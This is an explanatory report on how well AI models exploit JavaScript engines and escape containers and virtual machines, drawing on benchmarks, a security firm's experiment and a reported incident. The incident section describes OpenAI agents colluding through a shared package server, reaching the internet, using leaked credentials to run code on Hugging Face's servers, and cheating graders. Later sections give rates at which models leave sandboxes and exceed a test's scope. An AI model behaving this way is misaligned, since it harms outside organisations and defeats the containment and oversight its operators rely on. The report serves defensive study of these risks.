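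| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty part of V8 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight publicly available models in the study ran its own code under these conditions. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of both benchmarks, reports 21 bugs for Mythos Preview instead of 18 because it also counts the runs in which the harness coached the model.

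Mythos Preview's success rate is 44% on ExploitBench but 9% on ExploitGym's V8 cases with defences on. The choice of bugs probably explains much of the gap. Many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs came from automated testing, which finds crashes whether or not they are exploitable. ExploitBench also supplies the patch and allows three attempts. A percentage from either benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model could exploit the next V8 bug.

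An average attempt cost about $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, but on one bug Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts at a median cost of $43.

### Newer scores and what models remember

V8's sandbox held against almost all publicly available models in May 2026. By September it was no longer much of an obstacle on ExploitBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI gives full credit for a bug if the model runs code of its choice in any of five attempts, so Astra did this at least once in each of the 41 tasks.

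OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated this score, which would mean that the model's training data included the answers or something close to them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given. It then recalled and used a different, later-numbered V8 vulnerability that also worked on the old version of V8 in the test.

Lee and Brumley had anticipated part of this problem. Their grader changes the secret values and memory layout between rounds, so an agent cannot pass by copying fixed addresses from a published exploit. It gave no credit to 429 submissions that contained such addresses. Lee and Brumley found that agents mostly used general techniques, as a human specialist would, but did not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

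OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%. The newer bugs could be harder, and the older score included partial credit, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution.

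How much contamination matters depends on the target. If a company runs an old version of V8, an attacker's model can use everything it learned in training about that version, just as Astra did, so the contaminated score may be more realistic. For an engine with every update installed, the newer test is a better guide, although it still starts the model with a bug that somebody else found.

During the newer test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its attacks. OpenAI tests this ability more directly with SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. The agent must find a bug and produce an input that triggers it. Grading is harder than checking for a flag, because an input may trigger a bug other than the intended one. OpenAI found the public grader too inaccurate at telling these cases apart, so it added an AI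 agent to trace which bug each input triggered.

Scores on ExploitGym have risen too, though not to the maximum. Mythos Preview's 157 cases in May amount to 17.5%, and noze gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026 for approved security work, scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have used different time limits or settings from Wang and colleagues, but the rise is clear. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

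### Help from the people who built the tests

Security experts prepared all these tests, and their preparation may have helped the models. Heelan chose the scenarios and wrote the checks. Each ExploitBench task comes as an 80-gigabyte package with several ready-made versions of V8 and the usual debugging tools.

Lee and Brumley measured part of this effect by changing the harness while keeping the model the same. One variant added reminders to submit work and use the whole budget. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it still never ran its own code. They cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. Switching to the Codex harness reduced GPT-5.5's average cost from $51 to $10 and added success on one bug. Using the plain harness, Mythos Preview beat all of these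 results.

ExploitGym also suggests that expert-built harnesses do not explain the strongest results, although they can make an attack cheaper. It used ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with no special tools for writing exploits.

All the tests give agents their own copy of the target and a quick, reliable way to check each attempt. Under these conditions, according to Heelan, an attacker can get more exploits just by paying for more tokens. An attacker can easily meet them for a public interpreter such as QuickJS by downloading it and testing exploits on it. They are harder to meet when a wrong move could alert the target's owner.

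### From an engine exploit to a language filter

An exploit for a JavaScript engine gets past every language-level restriction that the engine enforces. The proxies in vm2, the syntax filter in n8n and the locked objects in Hardened JavaScript all depend on V8 keeping its own memory intact.

Heelan's experiment, ExploitGym and ExploitBench do not measure how well a model can find holes in the rules themselves. To find one, a model would have to notice that a permitted function does more than its author realised, as string formatting does in Python. This would take a thorough knowledge of the language but no control over memory. People have usually found such holes much faster than memory-safety bugs, so a model that can exploit V8 could probably find many of them, but these tests do not check that inference from a harder task to an apparently easier one. The tests also provide little evidence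 about CPython or Lua, whose bugs and defences differ from V8's.

The results matter most for products that run an old engine. Some vm2 users had a reason to stay on an old version of Node.js, because new features kept opening holes in the sandbox. ExploitBench shows how risky staying on an old version has become, since its agents start from exactly the information that a published fix reveals. In the runs where Mythos Preview gained some control outside the V8 sandbox, it took about two hours on average. Cloudflare installs V8 fixes within a day, which is fast by most standards, but a day is several times longer than two hours. An attacker would still have to make the exploit work reliably on someone else's machine, which ExploitBench does not cover.

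A model that writes a ten-line script for a customer is much less likely to break the engine on its own than these scores suggest, because it normally has no debugger, no copy of the engine's source code and only a few attempts. Providers' filters reduce the likelihood further. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

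However, an attacker can develop the exploit on their own computer, with a model that has no such filters and as many attempts as they can afford. The finished exploit is text, so they can type it into a public product that runs users' code, or plant it in a document, hoping the product's model will copy it into a script.

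## Tests in which models attack containers and virtual machines

A working exploit for V8 or QuickJS gives an attacker control of one process. If a product runs that process in a container or a virtual machine, the attacker still has to escape it. Three sources from 2026 show how well models can do this: a benchmark, an experiment by a security company, and a real break-in.

### SandboxEscapeBench

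Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. It gives a model a shell inside a container and checks whether the model can read a file outside the container. The researchers planted a publicly known weakness in each of the 18 tasks, so a model never has to discover a new one.

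Of the 18 tasks, eight concern the software that runs containers or its settings, six concern the Linux kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, partly by how long a professional would need. At level 1, the container has a bad setting, such as Docker's privileged mode, that a professional could exploit in less than ten minutes. Level 3 includes the 2024 runc flaw. Each level 5 task would take a professional one to two hours.

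To keep their own computers safe, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine and put the flag there:

```
researchers' computer
    virtual machine (holds the flag)
        container with a planted weakness
            shell that the model controls
```

The model is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness to look for. It has internet access and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. Each of the nine models in the original study had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

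GPT-5 escaped in about 50% of its attempts. It succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2, about 40% of the time at level 3, and never at levels 4 and 5. At level 3, it solved three of the seven tasks in nearly every attempt and never solved the other four. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, escaped in 16% of its attempts, and only at levels 1 and 2.

A model can score low even if it has the ability to escape. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its attempts. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before it ran out of tokens in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained something that looked like a refusal. An attacker who gets around the refusals might get it to escape more often.

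### Once in five attempts

The paper gives Claude Opus 4.5 an overall score of 49% in one place and 56% in another. The 49% is its success rate per attempt (44 of 90 planned attempts). The 56% matches the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts (10 of 18). The full results give a per-attempt rate of 52% because they count only the 84 attempts it completed. They also include two successes on a level 5 task, although the paper's text reports none at that level.

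A model's success rate per attempt can be much lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of solving the task at least once, and a model that succeeds on half of them has a 97% chance.

Marchand and colleagues later added newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts, or 84%. It succeeded once in five attempts at one of the two level 4 tasks and twice in five at the other.

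| Model | Tokens per attempt | Completed attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 18 of 18 |

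Even the models' ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 has the lowest success rate per attempt of the four newer models but solved the second-most tasks, although differences this small could be due to chance.

If an attacker can keep restarting in a fresh container, the chance of at least one success is a better measure of the danger than the success rate per attempt. Many attempts in the original study cost about $1, so an attacker could afford far more than five. The rate per attempt matters more if a failed attempt would alert someone, or if a company wants to know how likely a single hostile run is to escape.

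### A larger budget and broken machines

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens per attempt as the original ones, so their higher scores don't come only from better models. In the original study, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The comparison among the four newer models is fairer because they all had the same budget.

Mythos Preview failed to escape in 14 attempts, each time after breaking its own test environment. Sometimes an exploit crashed the virtual machine, and sometimes the container or its shell stopped responding. The final breakdown typically began about 16% of the way through the attempt, and the model could do nothing useful with the rest of its budget.

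Ignoring the crashes and reporting a 100% success rate would be too generous, since an attacker needs to run an exploit without crashing the target. On a real server, a crash might also alert the staff. But a crash does harm in itself if other customers share the machine, and the attacker may be able to try again once it restarts.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of its attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4. Two more experts later rated the tasks independently, and their ratings were mostly within one level of the originals. The time a professional would need is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Models may do well on the kernel tasks because people have written about those flaws in detail, but this is a guess.

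### Finding the weakness and using it

Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that identified the planted weakness. The hints helped both models a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens to use, which suggests that the models spend much of their early effort looking for the weakness. With larger budgets, the hints doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may learn useful things about its surroundings when it has to find the weakness without help.

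During development, models also reached the flag in four ways the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details in the virtual machine's software, and the other two exploited old kernels through flaws that the tasks were not about. The researchers closed these routes, but their experience suggests that an ordinary developer could easily leave one open.

Every escape in the original study used a publicly known vulnerability or a known type of misconfiguration. Marchand and colleagues therefore judged in March 2026 that a correctly configured, up-to-date container was still suitable for the models of the time, though they advised developers not to assume that plain Docker was enough. Their benchmark can't test whether a model could escape a system with no known weakness, because every task includes a known weakness.

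### Escapes from an ordinary virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, an August 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an experiment that started with an ordinary machine and removed known flaws as it went. An engineer at the company had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and asked it to escape from a virtual machine on the engineer's own Linux computer. The virtual machine used KVM and QEMU. QEMU imitates devices, as Firecracker does, but supports many more of them.

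By the post's own count, the agent escaped three times. The engineer updated the host after each of the first two, then tried Firecracker as well:

| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing some updates | A kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier | Host froze after about an hour |
| All of Debian's updates installed | Two flaws that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape |
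| QEMU and its networking library rebuilt from the latest source | Three zero-days, and a kernel flaw whose fix Debian had not yet shipped | Escape |
| Firecracker instead of QEMU | Kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed | Host froze, no escape |

The engineer counted three escapes, but only the last two were completed. In the first, the agent wrote its own exploit because no public one existed for the flaw, and the exploit froze the computer. The engineer counted it anyway because they were sure the agent would have made it work with more revision.

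The second result shows that a fully updated system can still have known flaws. The engineer had installed every update Debian offered for that version, but Debian had not yet fixed a publicly known flaw in a library that gives virtual machines network access. The library's developers had repaired another bug without labelling it a security problem, and Debian lacked that fix too. The agent combined the two bugs.

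The third escape is the most important here because it required more than publicly known flaws. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and combined four flaws in QEMU, the networking library and KVM. A few months earlier, Marchand and colleagues had not seen any model discover a new flaw in a container or kernel.

The conditions favoured the agent. The engineer expected crashes, so the agent started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there. An agent confined to the virtual machine would have lost its work in a crash and had less opportunity to inspect the host. The engineer could also check the finished exploits for cheating, and restarted the computer whenever it froze. The experiment used only one machine, running an older version of Debian.

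These limits make it hard to say how often such an agent would succeed elsewhere. The zero-days still matter, because an attacker who found them on another computer could use them from inside a virtual machine.

Some defences held. The agent found one flaw in QEMU that it could not use because the virtual machine had no display. In another attempt, the agent attacked the host's printing service, but mandatory access control kept it from reaching the flag. Together, these examples support removing features and adding limits around the programs that remain.

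Firecracker has fewer features to begin with, which may be why the agent could not escape from it. However, the post gives only one such result, and the engineer thought more time might have changed it. Firecracker has also had serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one from April that could let an attacker with administrator rights in the guest crash Firecracker and, under additional conditions, might also let them run code on the host.

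### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the models' test environment "highly isolated". The agents ran in containers and were not supposed to reach the internet.

They could reach Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted to supply software packages. It had internet access so that it could download packages, and many agents shared one login for it.

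The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to online files it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. Other agents then began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by the end of May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. The 8 May task resembles the spreadsheet example, except that a script can easily total a column, while this agent could not complete its task as set.

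In late June, agents took control of Artifactory itself, and their heavy use brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they had used to take control, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, having found new ways to send requests through Artifactory. They also rebuilt their message board, which had disappeared with the old installation.

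The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the agents used some to upload malicious datasets. Hugging Face's servers processed the datasets automatically, which let the agents run commands there. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

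The agents gained nothing in the test by doing this. Most had already cheated to get the flag they needed, but they had read that the grader also checked how an agent got it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI wrote most of the public technical account of its own failure, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and worked together (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), so their work is a better check on the agents' motives than on the details of the sandbox.

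### Which boundaries failed

Several boundaries failed during the incident:

| Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sandbox to internet | Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory and sent requests through it |
| One agent's sandbox to another's | Agents left messages and files in Artifactory |
| Sandbox to the virtual machine around it | Two agents gained administrator rights in the virtual machine on 9 July |
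| An Artifactory container to the server beneath it | Agents used a publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July |

OpenAI does not report that any agent broke through a hypervisor.

The most important failure was at the network boundary. One of the agents that took over their virtual machines on 9 July tried to connect to the internet from its machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It reached the internet only by going back to Artifactory, which was allowed to connect. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls an escape through a zero-day in software of this kind "a classic containment failure".

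Artifactory, like the service that Claude Cowork's network filter allowed, could do more than the people who permitted it had considered. Stronger containers would not have helped. Artifactory also undermined the separation between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board from separate sandboxes.

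The escape on 19 July was more like the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench. The kernel flaw was recent but public, and the agents adapted an existing exploit to the server. Installing the fix would have stopped that exploit, but it might not have stopped the agents, since they had already found several zero-days in Artifactory.

OpenAI afterwards required all work in that research environment to run in microVMs. It also removed Artifactory and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It now plans two independent layers of network control for risky work, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to bypass the network controls.

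### From virtual machines to language filters

If models can escape from containers and ordinary virtual machines, they can probably also escape from weaker restrictions inside a runtime, where an attacker has no kernel boundary to cross.

The easiest SandboxEscapeBench tasks may be better evidence than the V8 benchmarks that language-level restrictions fail to contain model-written code. Giving a container access to Docker's control interface is a policy failure, as are most holes in Python filters. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 found every planted weakness at levels 1 and 2 without a hint. However, these bad settings are well known, and a model can check for them from memory. A hole in a new language filter may not appear in any public description, so the model would have to understand that filter's rules.

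The agents in these tests also had much more freedom than a script inside a filter usually has. They could run shell commands, compile programs, download code and work for hours. A filtered script might have no access to files and only a few seconds to run. These limits slow the search for holes, though perhaps not by much if the product lets the model read each error message and try again, as many do. An attacker can also avoid them by testing against their own copy of the filter.

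One route into Hugging Face's servers went through software that processed datasets and treated some of their contents as Jinja templates. Jinja has an optional sandbox, which is a language-level restriction, but the software did not turn it on. Turning it on might have blocked that route. It would probably have only delayed the agents at best, because Jinja's sandbox has had escapes and the agents were already using a different flaw to read files from the servers.

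SandboxEscapeBench and Trail of Bits instructed the model to escape, so their results are weak evidence of how often a model would attack its sandbox without being told to. In a test after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the instructions and tools of its public products. Running agents this way reduces the risk from a model acting on its own, but it doesn't help if a person has planted hostile instructions or written the exploit in advance.

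A virtual machine is still a better barrier than a filter. GPT-5.6 Cyber needed about 12 hours and a chain of four flaws for its last escape, and it did not get out of Firecracker, whereas one flaw is often enough to get past a filter. But none of these tests ran the same model with the same budget against both an up-to-date language sandbox and an up-to-date container, so they do not show how much harder the container would be to escape.

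## Do models find escapes more readily than human attackers?

"More readily" could mean five things. Models might find more unknown flaws than people do, turn known flaws into working escapes more often, need less time and money for each attempt, make many more attempts, or be more inclined to try. A model could do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a model that is able to write a very good exploit may never try to write one.

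The answer also depends on which human attackers the models are compared with. A criminal who reuses published exploits is much easier to outdo than one of the few specialists who write new browser exploits. No public test seems to have compared models with people of known skill on the same up-to-date language sandbox under the same conditions, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Finding unknown flaws

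The security company Irregular tests this ability on real software and hardware, with a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two OpenAI models:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the scores compare two models with each other and neither with a human researcher. Results on the elite challenges suggest that some flaws were still beyond Astra. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not reliably show how difficult a challenge is for a model. The experts' ratings in SandboxEscapeBench had the same weakness.

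Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark comes closer to a comparison with humans, because somebody had already found each of its 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Very few people could match either score across so many programs. But a model may have read about some of these flaws in training, and the benchmark can't include flaws that nobody has found.

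Models also find flaws of that kind. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra discovered exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without help. These are among the software most heavily searched for flaws, and nearly all human attackers are unable to find new ones in them, though a few specialists do it for a living.

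### Who found the recent sandbox flaws

The record of language sandboxes themselves is less clear. Advisories and the accounts that go with them usually credit a person or a company, and seldom describe the tools:

| Software | Flaw | Who found it | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandasAI | Filter bypass, numbered February 2025 | NVIDIA's security testers | A model wrote the hostile code at the testers' prompting |
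| smolagents | Special attributes, September 2025 | JFrog | Credit does not reveal it |
| Redis | Use-after-free, October 2025 | Wiz, through Pwn2Own | Credit does not reveal it |
| n8n | Escape from expressions, January 2026 | JFrog | Credit does not reveal it |
| vm2 | 2026 advisories | Outside reporters and the maintainers | Credits generally do not reveal it |
| Monty | Use-after-free, spring 2026 | Owen Kwan of Veria Labs | Credit does not reveal it |
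| QuickJS | Zero-day, January 2026 | An agent that Heelan built | Yes |
| Wasmtime | 11 of 12 flaws, April 2026 | Its developers | Yes |
| Valkey | Seven advisories, January to August 2026 | Several researchers | Valkey attributes the increase to AI models |

The unclear rows should not be counted as human discoveries, because security companies were already using AI tools by 2025, and the standard format for CVE records lets finders credit a tool but doesn't require it. The surge of vm2 advisories in 2026 should not be credited to models either, because it began within months of the library's revival, when people would have looked harder at vm2 with or without AI.

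The vm2 reports that compared its code with the maintainers' numbered rules might be an exception, but their credits don't establish whether a model or a person did the comparison. A model could do this work quickly, but a patient person could also do it.

The most reliable human baseline dates from before models could do this work. Skilled people found holes in safelite.py, pysandbox and Google's Python code in less than a day each, which leaves a model little room to do better. The 13-year-old bug in Redis is more typical of the flaws where a model might help by searching for longer than a person would. Researchers at Wiz, who may or may not have used AI, found that one.

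### Exploiting known flaws

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on capture-the-flag tasks that involve both finding and exploiting a vulnerability. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Results were similar later in the year on Irregular's suite of 22 short, well-defined tasks, some of which cover exploitation. Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

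Models are clearly better than ordinary attackers at exploiting memory-safety bugs. Most people who attack web applications cannot write an exploit for a JavaScript engine, while Heelan's agents wrote dozens for QuickJS. It is much harder to say whether models are better than the best specialists, because specialists have not taken the same tests.

Holes in a language filter are different because they take little work to exploit. Once someone has explained that a permitted function leads to something more powerful, a competent programmer can often write the escape in minutes, and most of vm2's known flaws already had a public exploit. A model has little advantage over a human attacker in these cases. Its advantage is larger when the maintainers publish a fix without a demonstration, and an attacker has to work out the flaw from the code change.

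### A hardened network in December 2026

The most demanding public result comes from a test of both finding and exploiting weaknesses. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network for practising attacks. The Institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models compromised it without help in every run they completed, doing original security research in the process, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

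Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The extra access matters most for judging skill, since getting a first foothold is often a large part of the work. The lack of defenders matters most for predicting real attacks, because an agent could act conspicuously without being stopped.

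Even so, models improved a great deal over eight months. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the Institute's 32-step range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI. GPT-5.5 became the second soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network it attacked likewise had no active defences. AISI acknowledges that its ranges at the time also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

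The Institute believes the December result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies for that rating if it either develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

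Attacking a company network is a different task from escaping a sandbox, and neither model had to get past a Python filter. But simpler attacks have usually been enough to break language filters. A model that can break into a hardened network with no planted weakness could probably also find a function that a denylist overlooked.

### Time and cost per attempt

The clearest timed comparison with people is in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.5 solved one such task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The Institute estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. That ratio comes from a single task and an estimated human time, so it probably doesn't hold for other work.

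The Institute also has a broader measure, the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take human experts. A hypothetical model with an 80% time horizon of two hours would succeed in about 80% of attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may well finish much sooner than the expert.

In February 2026 the Institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The horizon would grow a little under threefold a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection. All of these measurements limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which probably understates their ability, because the Institute has found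 that higher token limits raise success rates.

Cost also suggests that models have an advantage over human attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the whole Zero Energy network was $168, less than a security consultant's daily rate in most rich countries. That figure excludes the labor of building the test and preparing the tools. An attacker would have some of those costs too, but could spread them over many targets.

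Using a model saves an attacker the least money on the kind of sandbox that Python programmers kept breaking in an afternoon, because an expert who needs an hour costs little more than a model that needs ten minutes. But a model also lets people who aren't experts break these sandboxes.

### A thousand attempts at one boundary

A model can also keep trying when a person would have gone home. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model escapes from some sandbox in 0.3% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

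1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

An attacker would thus have about a 95% chance of at least one escape, even though the success rate per attempt is so low that an ordinary test of five or ten attempts would almost certainly produce none.

The weak point is independence. A sandbox doesn't change between attempts. If it has no hole that the model is able to find, the thousandth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A success rate of 0.3% is an average, and very different situations can produce it:

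| How an average of 0.3% could arise | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts at one sandbox |
|---|---|
| Every sandbox gives way in 0.3% of attempts | About 95% |
| One sandbox in 10 has a hole, which the model finds in 3% of attempts | About 10% |
| One sandbox in 100 has a hole, which the model finds in 30% of attempts | About 1% |

The figures in the table are invented, but GPT-5's results on SandboxEscapeBench look more like the lower rows, because it solved some of the harder tasks nearly every time and never solved others.

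An attacker who targets many products does better than one who targets a single product. If the attacker makes one attempt at each of 1,000 sandboxes that share no code, the chance of at least one escape depends on the average escape rate per attempt, and is about 95% in all three rows. But real products often share code. A hole in one version of vm2 exposes every application that relies on that version.

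An attacker can also make the attempts less alike, for example by using longer budgets, different instructions or several models. According to Pogorelec, an unnamed security company told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the company had tried. So models miss partly different bugs, though at least one other model also found each of the rest.

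Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left each other notes, so later agents started from what earlier ones had learned. Dependence can help the defender if repeated failures set off an alarm and somebody closes the account, but there is no alarm if the attacker is working on a downloaded copy of the sandbox.

A hundred human attackers bring different training and hunches, so their attempts are probably less alike than a hundred runs of one model. That would be one reason to expect bug bounties to keep finding escapes after a model has stopped finding new ones, though the evidence for it is thin.

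### Inclination to try

Models can't be more inclined to attack than human attackers, who have already decided to do so. A fairer comparison is with the programmer who would otherwise have written the spreadsheet script, and that programmer almost never tries to escape restrictions.

Anthropic has measured how often its models escape deliberately weakened sandboxes that leave something useful within reach. In an evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time. The rates for newer models were much lower, at 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*).

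A second test, Siren, provides more detail. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in such sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the job. Siren has 26 environments, built from Docker containers, Linux namespaces and virtual machines, and nobody tells the model that it may leave.

Siren distinguishes reaching outside from misuse, which means using what is there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. A company that wants its boundary to hold should also care about how often models reach outside, because an agent that does so has found a way out even if it does no harm.

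The wording of the task affected the models more than pressure did. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. Some prompts told the model that it had wide powers over its machine, or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything it had looked at. Removing that text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. Many developers include such instructions for good reasons.

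O’Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three remedies:

- describing the sandbox and its rules in the prompt, which made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside
- giving the model a tool for reporting a weakness, which cut the rate by 7 to 33 points
- auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run

With all three, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Using all three takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only helps against a model acting on its own initiative, not against planted instructions or a finished exploit.

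The low rates also come from tests, and models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a separate behavioural audit in which Anthropic's reviewers looked at internal readings from Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings connected an awareness of being tested to a real choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The 3.1% could therefore underestimate the rate in real work. It could also overestimate it, because the scenarios were built to be tempting.

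Behaviour outside the weakened sandboxes is mixed. AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with its safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity. The trend also differs between companies. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

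Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, which scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found only four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it had real internet access.

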